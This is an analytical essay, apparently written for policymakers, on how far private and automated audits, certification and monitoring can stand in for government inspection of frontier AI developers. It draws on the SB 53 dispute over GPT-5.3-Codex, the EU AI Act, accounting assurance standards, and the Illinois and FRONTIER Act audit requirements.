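# Private automated audits as a substitute for government inspection of AI systems

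## What inspection, audit, certification and monitoring each do

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence need a way to find out whether companies follow the rules. The older way is inspection, in which a regulator, a public body with the power to enforce the rules, uses its own staff and its legal powers to enter premises, demand information or run tests. Lawmakers are now also turning to assurers, which are private bodies, independent of the developer, that check an AI system or a company and report what they find. Several US laws and bills use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an assurer that the government has licensed or approved. Software can do much of an assurer's work. Officials who must decide how far assurers can take over from inspectors face confusing terminology, because people use "audit", "certification" and "monitoring" loosely for activities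 that differ considerably in their powers and consequences.

### One disputed framework, four kinds of check

In early February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify risks before a release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, which calls for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when a model with high cyber risk also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods, and that this model lacks it. The company also called its own wording ambiguous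 and acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

The dispute has legal weight because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a set threshold of training computation to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. An earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up the idea of requiring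 audits.

SB 53 also gives nobody the power to enter a developer's offices or test its model, so the EU's AI Act offers a better example of AI inspection. Article 92 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission then demand source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. With such access, an inspector could measure Codex's autonomy directly instead of arguing over OpenAI's proxies. Her criterion, the stated requirement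 against which she judges the evidence, would be the AI Act and not OpenAI's framework. A bad result can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open.

An audit checks evidence against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Here the criterion would be the disputed clause. The auditor would have access under a contract, or under a statute that obliges the developer to let her in. She would ask for the release records, the decisions of OpenAI's internal safety group and the results of the proxy tests, and then write an opinion on whether the company kept to the clause. If she found that it had not, OpenAI might change its practice and customers might leave, but the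 company would face a penalty only if the Attorney General acted on her report.

A certifier would probably never examine the clause. Certification is a formal statement by an assurer that a system or organisation meets a standard for a stated period. ISO, the international standards body, describes it as written assurance from an independent body, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) extends it to products, processes, systems and persons. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies, governance and risk processes. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that a certificate under this standard is not evidence of how a model behaves. A certifier assessing OpenAI would check whether the company has a working process for classifying models and approving releases, and could issue the certificate with the Codex dispute still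 open. If the process failed, the certifier would refuse or withdraw the certificate.

Continuous monitoring is automated checking of a system's records or behaviour while it is in use. A tool connected to OpenAI's deployment records could compare each model's risk category with the safeguards switched on for it, and raise an alert within minutes if one was missing. But the programmer who writes the rule must choose whether "high cyber risk" triggers it alone or only together with "long-range autonomy". That choice decides the point on which OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree, quite possibly without anyone outside noticing.

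| Activity | Who does it, under what power | Criterion | How often | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The regulator's staff, under statute | The law | When the regulator chooses, within legal limits | Orders, fines, removal from the market |
| Audit | An assurer, under contract or a statutory audit duty | Any stated requirement, including the company's own framework | Once, at intervals, or after an event such as a release | A critical report; penalties only where a law attaches them |
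| Certification | An assurer, under contract | A published standard | Before the certificate starts and at renewal | Refusal or withdrawal of the certificate |
| Continuous monitoring | Software that the developer, an assurer or the regulator runs, with access by consent or by law | A rule precise enough to program | Constantly or nearly so | An alert that somebody has to follow up |

Inspection and private audit are easy to confuse in two cases. First, standards bodies use "inspection" for any examination of a product, process, service or installation against requirements (see the definition on the *Inspection* page of ERA, the EU's railway agency), so a private firm with no public power can "inspect" in that sense. Second, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Although private people do the work, this is much closer to inspection than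 to a hired audit, because the regulator keeps the power to demand access and decides on any penalty.

### The parties, and how sure the assurer is

When a regulator reads an assurer's report instead of inspecting a company itself, it enters a relationship that accountants defined long ago. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is their main rulebook for audits of anything other than past financial accounts. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination; in the Codex case that is OpenAI. The practitioner is the assurer. The intended users are the people who will use the report to make decisions, such as a regulator, an insurer or a business customer. The company may be one of the intended users but not the only one, and the assurer cannot be the company or an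 intended user.

ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that either the company or the users of the report may hire the assurer, and that the assurer's responsibilities depend on which of them does. A company usually hires an assurer to raise other people's confidence in it, and some of those people may be strangers who find the report on a website and misunderstand its purpose. Users who hire an assurer do so for their own purposes and take on duties to the assurer. A regulator that plans to rely on a report therefore has good reason to be a named user with a say in the scope, even when the developer pays.

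Another role is the measurer, who applies the criteria to the facts. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the assurer measures, and the assurer checks the result. For example, OpenAI runs its autonomy tests, and the auditor examines whether it ran and reported them properly. In a direct engagement, the assurer does the measuring. An official should ask which kind of engagement a report describes, because an attestation can leave a weak test in place if the agreed criteria accept it.

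Assurers also work to different levels of confidence. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that "the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. A hurried reader may think the two statements are alike, but an assurer can write the second after looking in few places. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from a level that raises users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount to one just short of reasonable assurance. Because the range is so wide, a limited assurance report has to include a fuller summary of the work done, which is the part to read first.

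Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assurers test selectively, use judgement throughout, and find much of their evidence persuasive rather than conclusive. An official ordinarily cannot turn the level of assurance into a number, such as a 95 percent chance that no breach exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, tied to how much access the auditor gets.

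An assurer that cannot give a fully favourable conclusion has three alternatives. A qualified conclusion is favourable except for a stated problem. An adverse conclusion means that the company's statement is wrong in a way that matters throughout. In a disclaimer, the assurer declines to reach any conclusion because it lacks evidence. The disclaimer may be the most useful of these to a regulator, because a developer can cause one by withholding records, and a law that attaches consequences only to adverse conclusions would reward the withholding.

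None of this helps if the criterion is bad. Brown reports the accountants' conditions, which are that a criterion must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A stated tolerance for differences in selection rates between demographic groups can meet them, but "the system is fair" does not. OpenAI's clause, judging by the company's own account of it, has trouble meeting the last condition. Moving from reasonable to limited assurance does not fix a bad criterion, because under the IAASB's standard a criterion unsuitable for one level is unsuitable for the other. Someone with authority over the text has to fix the criterion before an auditor can usefully audit against it.

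### Behaviour, procedures and claims

The Codex dispute raises three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the model can work alone for long periods, which is about the model's behaviour and requires testing the model. The second is whether OpenAI took the steps that its framework prescribes for a model in the "high" category, which is about the company's procedures and requires release records, minutes and interviews. The third is whether OpenAI's public statement that it had complied was true, and an auditor has to check that statement against both kinds of evidence.

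Brundage and colleagues make a related distinction between evaluation, which measures the properties of systems and organisations, and verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. They want auditors to do both, and they warn against judging a whole company by one part of it, such as a single model tested in isolation.

A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. A company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model if the procedures are weak. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the minimum SB 53 requires is little more than adopting a voluntary plan of one's choice and being honest about it. An auditor could confirm full compliance with such a plan without showing whether the model is dangerous. The law's penalties also treat honesty and compliance separately. The California Legislature exempted reasonable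 statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading claims, but did not exempt reasonable, good-faith failures to follow the framework. If OpenAI misread its own clause honestly and reasonably, it could avoid liability for its claim but still be liable for not following the procedure.

Assurers have the most practice at checking procedures. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits at the level of reasonable assurance. Brown reports that most of the requirements were procedural, covering whether a platform had a risk process, documented its systems and followed its policies. The large accounting firms could audit these, but criteria for how the algorithms actually behaved were largely missing, and each firm had to build its own. Brown writes for BABL AI, an audit firm that lobbied for this audit model, so his verdict that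 the framework held up deserves some caution. His admission that the field was not ready on the technical side is easier to believe because it runs against his interest.

### What "automated" can mean

An assurer who advertises an automated audit may have automated any of four steps, and the risks differ at each.

Software can collect evidence by copying deployment logs or recording which version of a model is in service. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for a developer to hand over. This is also evidence collection, though a summary can leave things out. Software can also run tests by sending a model thousands of prompts and storing the replies. It is good at such repetitive work, and a second party can rerun the same tests to check the results.

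Judging the results is harder to automate. Another AI model may mark each reply as acceptable or as a failure, but it will make mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures examined that it correctly flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. An official who does not know both figures cannot tell whether a report of no failures means that the replies contained none or that the model missed them.

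The last step is issuing the conclusion, and accountants' rules leave little room for automating it. Under the IAASB's standard, the practitioner has sole responsibility for the conclusion, and relying on an outside expert does not reduce that responsibility. The IAASB wrote this with human specialists in mind, but it is hard to see why relying on software should reduce the practitioner's responsibility either. A tool that reports test scores without an opinion is closer to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, a report of factual findings that they do not count as assurance. Software is more promising for withdrawing conclusions, because a mistaken withdrawal delays the developer and costs it money, while a mistaken approval can expose the public to harm. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their stated assumptions stop holding, for instance after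 a material change to the model.

### Four ways to combine assurers and inspectors

Under replacement, the regulator accepts the assurer's conclusion instead of inspecting. This saves the most public money but places the heaviest demands on the assurer, who must catch at least what an inspector would have caught. It is also the arrangement critics have in mind. Among the views gathered for NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), civil society groups were suspicious of any regime that "outsources key aspects of the process to industry", while business groups objected to compulsory audits because standards were scarce and costs high. The comparison also depends on what the assurer would replace. SB 53 sets up no inspection, and the Codex complaint came from a watchdog group, so an audit in California would add a missing check rather than replace government inspection.

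Under screening, assurers examine every case and the regulator inspects the ones they flag, so scarce inspectors go where problems seem most likely. Screening depends heavily on the assurers' sensitivity, meaning the share of actual failures they flag, because inspectors never see the failures that assurers miss.

Under addition, the regulator inspects as much as before and assurers carry out further checks. Brundage and colleagues see the auditing they propose as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it. Addition is the safest choice, but it saves the regulator nothing, so a finance ministry may later use the audits to justify cutting inspectors. Audits would then replace inspections without anyone having tested whether the assurers could do the inspectors' work.

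Under supervised assurance, assurers check the developers and the regulator checks the assurers. One tool is accreditation, a formal finding by a higher body that an assurer is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues propose creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees company auditors. The other tool is re-inspection, in which the regulator checks a case an assurer has already examined. Re-inspecting flagged cases shows the regulator how often assurers raise false alarms, but it must also re-inspect some of the cases they passed to learn how often they miss real failures.

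## Deciding which inspection tasks private assurers can take

The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) uses the files of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, an Indian state's environmental regulator, to reconstruct how the board dealt with one industrial plant. The board inspected the plant on 5 September 2008 and in January ordered it to close. The owners installed pollution-control equipment. The board inspected twice more, apparently found the equipment inadequate, and in May ordered the plant to close again. The owners then changed their production process, and after a fourth inspection the board withdrew the closure order on 24 June.

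Those ten months involved several different jobs. Somebody chose this plant over hundreds of others, got inside, took samples, decided what the readings meant, judged a repair, and had the power to close it. An official who asks whether private assurers could "do the inspections" of AI developers is asking about all of these jobs at once, and the answer is different for each.

### The jobs inside an inspection

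| Task | Can a private assurer do it? | Can software do it? | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Only among her own clients | It can rank cases by recorded warning signs | A view of the whole industry, including complaints from outsiders |
| Demanding evidence | As far as a contract or statute gives her access | It can collect records and notice gaps | The power to insist when a developer refuses |
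| Testing | Yes | Yes, for tests that it can repeat | In time, the regulator's own skill |
| Interpreting vague rules | She can propose a reading | It can apply a reading that a person has fixed | A public decision that others can challenge |
| Following unexpected leads | If her terms of engagement allow it | It can flag oddities in the data it receives | The freedom to change the subject of the inquiry |
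| Ordering fixes | She can recommend them or make a certificate depend on them | It can repair some defects and retest | Legal force |
| Punishing | Only by refusing or withdrawing a certificate, unless a law lets her fine | It can calculate a fixed fine | Accountability, and penalties fitted to the case |

Testing is the easiest inspection task to hand over, and an assurer may well have better engineers than the regulator. But officials who never test models themselves will gradually find it harder to tell a good test from a poor one, and they need that skill to supervise the assurer.

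Following up unexpected leads is harder to hand to a private assurer. Suppose an assurer checking that a developer ran its pre-release tests finds a message suggesting that staff repeated a failed test until the model passed. A government inspector could set aside other work, demand the discarded results and question whoever ran the tests. The assurer has agreed a scope, and usually a fee, in advance, and to expand the scope or raise the fee she must ask the company she is investigating. A contract could give her the right to follow such leads at the developer's expense, but a developer has little reason to offer that unless the law requires it. Auditing software might flag the repeated test if it were connected to the right log, but it would miss the message unless someone had also connected it to the messaging system.

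Refusing a certificate punishes a developer only if customers value certificates or the law requires them. Legislators could give private bodies stronger sanctions, or could have software impose fines from a fixed schedule, which is easy to program and looks fair. But Kang and Silveira's study of water-pollution enforcement in California gives a reason to hesitate about fixed schedules. They found that most of the variation in punishment for similar violations reflected differences in polluters' compliance costs, and little reflected individual regulators' preferences. They estimate that preventing regulators from tailoring punishments would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance by the polluters whose violations do the most harm. These findings come from an economic model of one state's water rules, so they don't establish how AI developers should be fined.

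### Rules, tests and judgements

How much an official can delegate also depends on the requirement being checked. A program can check some requirements by applying a fixed rule. If a law tells developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, a program can compare the time of discovery with the time of the report, and the assurer has little to do beyond confirming that both times are genuine. But somebody must first decide whether an event was an incident, and lawmakers can take years to define the term. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable one. If a developer never classifies an event as an incident, the program will find no violation, because the 72-hour period never begins.

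Other requirements need a test. To find out whether a model refuses requests for help in making a pathogen, an assurer collects many such requests, sends them to the model and grades the replies. Software can do most of this, but people still have to decide which requests count as asking for such help (a question about growing a virus for a vaccine may or may not) and what share of them the model must refuse in order to pass. Once the regulator has decided both, a private assurer can run the test about as well as a public inspector, provided that she tests the same model that customers use.

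Deciding whether a safety measure is adequate takes judgement. For example, a developer might respond to a rise in its model's hacking ability by monitoring for abusive accounts and banning them. To decide whether that is enough, someone has to estimate how many attackers would get through and how much damage they would do, then decide how much damage the public should accept in exchange for a useful product. An assurer can supply evidence for the estimates, but neither she nor a piece of software has the standing to make the final decision on the public's behalf.

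Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, think technical standard-setting is the wrong way to regulate discrimination, for example, even when the discrimination happens inside a technical system. A 2021 ISO technical report offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, but elsewhere in the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and statistics are one kind of evidence among several.

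A regulator can turn a judgement into a test by writing a number into the rule, for instance by requiring a model to refuse 99 percent of a published set of requests. Assurers can then take over the work, but the developer can train the model on the published set, and the safeguard may still fail against requests outside it. Choosing the number also means deciding in advance, for every case, how reliable a safeguard must be, so the regulator should choose it, not the assurers.

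### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, would delegate far more than testing. They start from two problems, which the 2026 version of *Regulatory Markets* calls a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. Governments lack the expertise to turn their aims into technical rules for AI. Industry bodies have that expertise, but voters cannot hold them to account for the value judgments in such rules.

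The proposed solution is a market in regulation. For self-driving cars, for example, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private firms as regulators if they can show that their methods achieve it. Every car company must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulator writes the detailed requirements and looks for violations, perhaps by running machine learning over the cars' driving data. Unlike an assurer, who only checks and reports, it can also collect fines with the government's authority. The government tracks the accident rates among each regulator's customers and can suspend or revoke its licence if the results are bad. Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency because they must all meet the quality required by their licences.

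Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators mainly because they expect them to attract investment in new ways of supervising AI. They doubt that government engineers would have the incentive or the support to invent these methods, whereas a private firm that finds a cheaper way to meet the government's target can take customers from its rivals. The government's workload would also shrink. In their illustration, officials would oversee 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

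Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat and that governments might neglect to watch them. As examples, they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the US aviation regulator's underfunded oversight before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also warn that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI.

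The plan also works only if a government can observe outcomes. Cars crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's customers with another's. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, and until one happened, careful and careless regulators would have the same record of zero. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could also stress-test a private regulator's procedures, for example by trying to break into the software of drones under its supervision. That could work for some AI risks, but the plan was proposed because governments lack technical skill, and officials would need much of that skill to run the tests.

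### What software can take over

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) approach the question by considering cost. They expect AI agents to do a growing share of the work that regulation imposes on companies, and they call this automated compliance. Their examples include searching a model for flaws, running safety benchmarks, protecting model weights from hackers, filing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. These are mainly the developer's tasks, but an assurer could use similar tools to check them.

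O'Keefe and Frazier also list tasks that resist automation. An AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre. Some red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its weaknesses, requires human attackers by design. Software also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a rule requiring a developer to withhold the weights of its most advanced models for six months. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, adds rules that require people to deal with one another, such as scrutiny by a board or consultation with the public, and rules too ambiguous to apply mechanically. Ohm still expects compliance costs to fall so close to zero that most regulations will impose a negligible burden, though he excludes the cost of changing the product itself. O'Keefe and Frazier expect higher remaining costs. They also object that forecasting low compliance costs does not settle what legislators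 should do in the meantime.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law dormant until software can do the compliance work cheaply. Their example, in which all the figures are placeholders, is an imaginary law against exporting certain model weights without authorisation. The law covers a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing power and if, compared with using the internet alone, it raises an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent or cuts the cost by 50 percent. Human experts do much of this measurement today, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify the models the law covers. The system must wrongly include no more than 1 percent of the models outside the law and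 miss no more than 1 percent of those inside it. It must also cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, be available to every firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person can review.

The human review matters even with error rates of 1 percent. If the system tests 1,000 models and 10 of them are dangerous, it will flag about 10 dangerous models and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly half of the flagged models will be harmless. The Secretary would also have trouble confirming how often the system misses dangerous models, since that requires testing it on many models already known to be dangerous.

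O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger may bring a law into force too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the software that can detect them. They argue that triggers would encourage developers to build the software, because the law creates a market for it. But a trigger may also give companies that the law would bind a reason not to build it, since they gain from every month in which no tool qualifies. A trigger suits rules whose main danger is their cost to small firms, but it is a poor choice for a risk that a government could not tolerate for a year or two while waiting for the software.

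Under another of O'Keefe and Frazier's proposals, a developer that properly uses an approved compliance tool might receive fewer or less intrusive inspections, or a presumption of compliance that the regulator could rebut. They would deny these benefits to a company that fed the tool incomplete or misleading information. But a regulator often needs an inspection to discover that, so reducing inspections far enough would protect the companies that should lose the benefits.

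Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, sketch a system that would repair violations as well as find them. One program, the "Inspector", uses information about an AI system to determine whether it complies. If it doesn't, the Inspector sends a diagnosis to a second program, the "Mechanic", which might filter a dataset, retrain a model or amend a document. The process repeats until the Inspector finds that the system complies. This follows the Gujarat sequence without the closure orders, and might take hours instead of months. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditing firm or a regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic, so that outsiders could check compliance without having access to everything. However, an Inspector with limited access may be unable to identify exactly what needs repair.

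For now this is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane acknowledge its gaps. The Inspector needs complete, current and trustworthy information, and if a relevant fact is missing it may pass a system that breaks the law. Verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to what it describes is an unsolved problem. They concede that if compliance has grey areas, the value of the whole approach is in doubt. They would also let the developer set the limits at which the Mechanic abandons a repair because it costs too much or harms the model's performance. An AI regulator shouldn't leave that decision to the developer, just as the Gujarat board did not let the plant's owners decide when a repair had become too expensive.

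### Five developers and a government tester

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, doubts that the most advanced models need a private assessment market. She was commenting on a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, under which private assessors would examine frontier developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would certify the assessors. Khan argues that governments use such schemes when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, but that there are only about five frontier developers and hardly any qualified private assessors. She says a government team could be quicker to set up, would not take fees from the companies it assessed, and could work close to the classified information that some tests need.

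In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues that more money for CAISI would not be enough because nobody has yet invented the tests its staff would need. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield says licensed verifiers would draw money and talent into the science of measurement. She helped develop the IVO model and is arguing for a bill based on it, but the shortage of tests is real, and Khan makes a similar point about measuring loss of control.

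But the shortage does not clearly favour private verifiers. A government that cannot yet measure whether a model is safe will also struggle to judge whether a verifier deserves a licence. Instead of licensing verifiers, it could pay outside researchers to invent tests and have its own staff run them. OpenAI's plan already includes grants to organisations that develop evaluations, and Khan thinks such support is probably necessary. She worries about who has final say over the methods, because whoever defines the benchmark for a danger decides what counts as dangerous.

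The small number of developers also weakens the market that Hadfield wants. If three verifiers shared five developers, at least one verifier would have no more than one client, and failing that client's model would put its income at risk. Hadfield and Clark respond that their verifiers would work in many countries, and Hadfield expects other verifiers to find customers among companies that sell chatbots and business agents. Those customers help only if the same firms can do both kinds of work, and checking a customer-service agent takes different skills from testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

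Khan's alternative also has problems. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks that would cover the computing for evaluations but leave the agency struggling to match industry salaries and build classified facilities. Many of its recruits would have to come from the companies it assesses, and some would presumably hope to go back. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so models would be most likely to be released without a completed assessment when the agency was busiest. Khan also accepts that the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and that a mixture of public and private assessors would then be reasonable.

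On balance, her argument is the stronger one for the few most capable models, provided that legislators fund the staff. It is weak for the thousands of companies that use AI to screen job applicants or approve loans, because no government is likely to test all of those systems itself.

### Knowing where to look

Whoever does the testing has to decide where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution board to try to measure how much that decision matters. They randomly divided 960 plants into two equal groups and doubled the inspection rate for one. They assigned the extra visits at random so that officials could not choose where to send them. The officials who decided how to respond to violations did not know which reports came from the experiment.

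The extra visits achieved little. At the end of the study, about 60 percent of pollution readings met the legal standard at plants that received neither extra visits nor a reminder letter that the researchers were also testing. Extra visits alone raised that figure by about 2.5 percentage points, which is too small to rule out chance. A separate analysis found an effect that met only a weak standard of statistical significance.

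Duflo and colleagues think the visits went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the board chose itself. The board seldom acted on lesser violations. In the control group, it took no action against the plant about 83 percent of the time, though it was much less lenient when readings were more than five times the limit. A random visit was therefore likely to lead to a report but no consequences.

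To separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing them well, the researchers modeled how the board picks its targets. The model implies that half the plants get less than one visit a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations with this model, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The threefold figure is a calculation based on the experiment, not a direct result of it. The researchers also found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

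Public inspectors made both kinds of visit, so the study cannot show that a private assurer would be worse at choosing where to inspect. But it is evidence against spreading inspections evenly, as a law requiring one audit per developer per year would do. An assurer would also find it hard to choose as the board did, because she sees only her own clients, while the regulator can compare companies and hear complaints about all of them.

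The threefold advantage may not carry over to frontier AI. With five developers, a regulator needs little help choosing which company to inspect. The harder choice is which models, which internal uses and which of thousands of possible tests deserve the time within each company. The Gujarat officials could draw on earlier visits to the same plants and on readings they could compare with a numerical limit. An AI regulator starts with little such history, and some of it goes out of date whenever a developer replaces a model. The worst failures may also occur without the smaller violations that would have alerted an inspector.

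Companies that use AI for hiring or lending are much more like Gujarat's plants, with many sites, repeated violations of varying size and too few inspectors. Assurers' test results and monitoring data could give the regulator the kind of information that Gujarat's pollution board lacked, and the regulator would still decide whom to visit. It should choose a small share of visits at random. Random inspections did little to improve Gujarat's air, but they reached plants that officials would have passed over and helped Duflo and colleagues assess how well officials chose which plants to inspect.

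## What current laws and bills assign to private assurers

Legislators have seldom divided inspection into separate tasks. They usually require a company to buy an audit and leave the government's own powers largely unchanged.

The table compares five arrangements. Illinois SB 315 covers developers of the most advanced models, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use hiring software. Two more come from the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as introduced in July 2026. A revised version has since succeeded them, but the July text sets out the design in detail. The last is the EU's "notified body", an organisation that a national authority designates to assess products before they go on sale.

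| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July), compliance audit | FRONTIER Act (July), IVO | EU notified body | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, at $5 billion and $10 billion | Providers of some biometric systems and of AI in some regulated products | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring or promotion tools |
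| What is checked | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Conformity with the AI Act | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Who appoints and pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, choosing a licensed IVO | The provider, choosing a designated body | The employer or the tool's vendor |
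| Access | Required by the Act | Whatever is reasonably necessary | The same, unredacted | Documents and data; the model itself if necessary | No special right |
| Who sees the report | The public (redacted), a state agency, the Attorney General | The public (redacted), the Commerce Department, attorneys general | The Commerce Department and the developer at once, then the public (redacted) | The provider; authorities learn of the certificate | The public, in summary |
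| Effect of a pass | No immunity | No immunity | None for the developer; the IVO is immune from most lawsuits | The provider may sell the system | The employer may use the tool for a year |
| Powers the state keeps | Lawsuits and fines | Lawsuits and fines | The same, plus extra assessments and emergency orders | Inspection, withdrawal, recall | Investigation and fines |
| Arrangement | Addition | Addition | Supervised assurance with screening | Supervised assurance, with inspection kept | Addition |

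None of the five abolishes government inspection, but little of it existed in the United States to begin with. Under the IVO plan, the government would depend on private test results even when it used its strongest powers.

### Illinois, and the auditors due by New Year

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, like California's law, places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the Skadden memorandum *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These larger developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act and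 assess their internal controls. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

Among other things, the Act requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework must address ten topics. The developer chooses most of what it promises under each. In a case like the Codex dispute, the auditor would not have to decide whether OpenAI's clause was strict enough.

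The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can sue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to get the audit is itself a violation. Nothing in Levi and colleagues' account suggests that a clean report protects a developer from a lawsuit. LegiScan lists the emergency management agency's jobs as running the reporting systems, issuing guidance and preparing annual reports. The list doesn't include inspection, so the audit adds a check that Illinois would otherwise not have.

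Some developers should have auditors well before 2028. On December 3, 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under an existing accord, and the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. Stan reports that the deadlines for control standards fall in January, so the first auditors will be hired before they have criteria to audit against, unless the companies give them others.

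### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the leading developers into two tiers by how much money they received and spent over the previous 36 months.

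The lower tier, "large" developers, covers those with at least $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It would include a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which the Illinois revenue test would miss. A large developer must hire a third party each year to audit whether it has followed its own framework. The audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, except that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not pass by promising very little.

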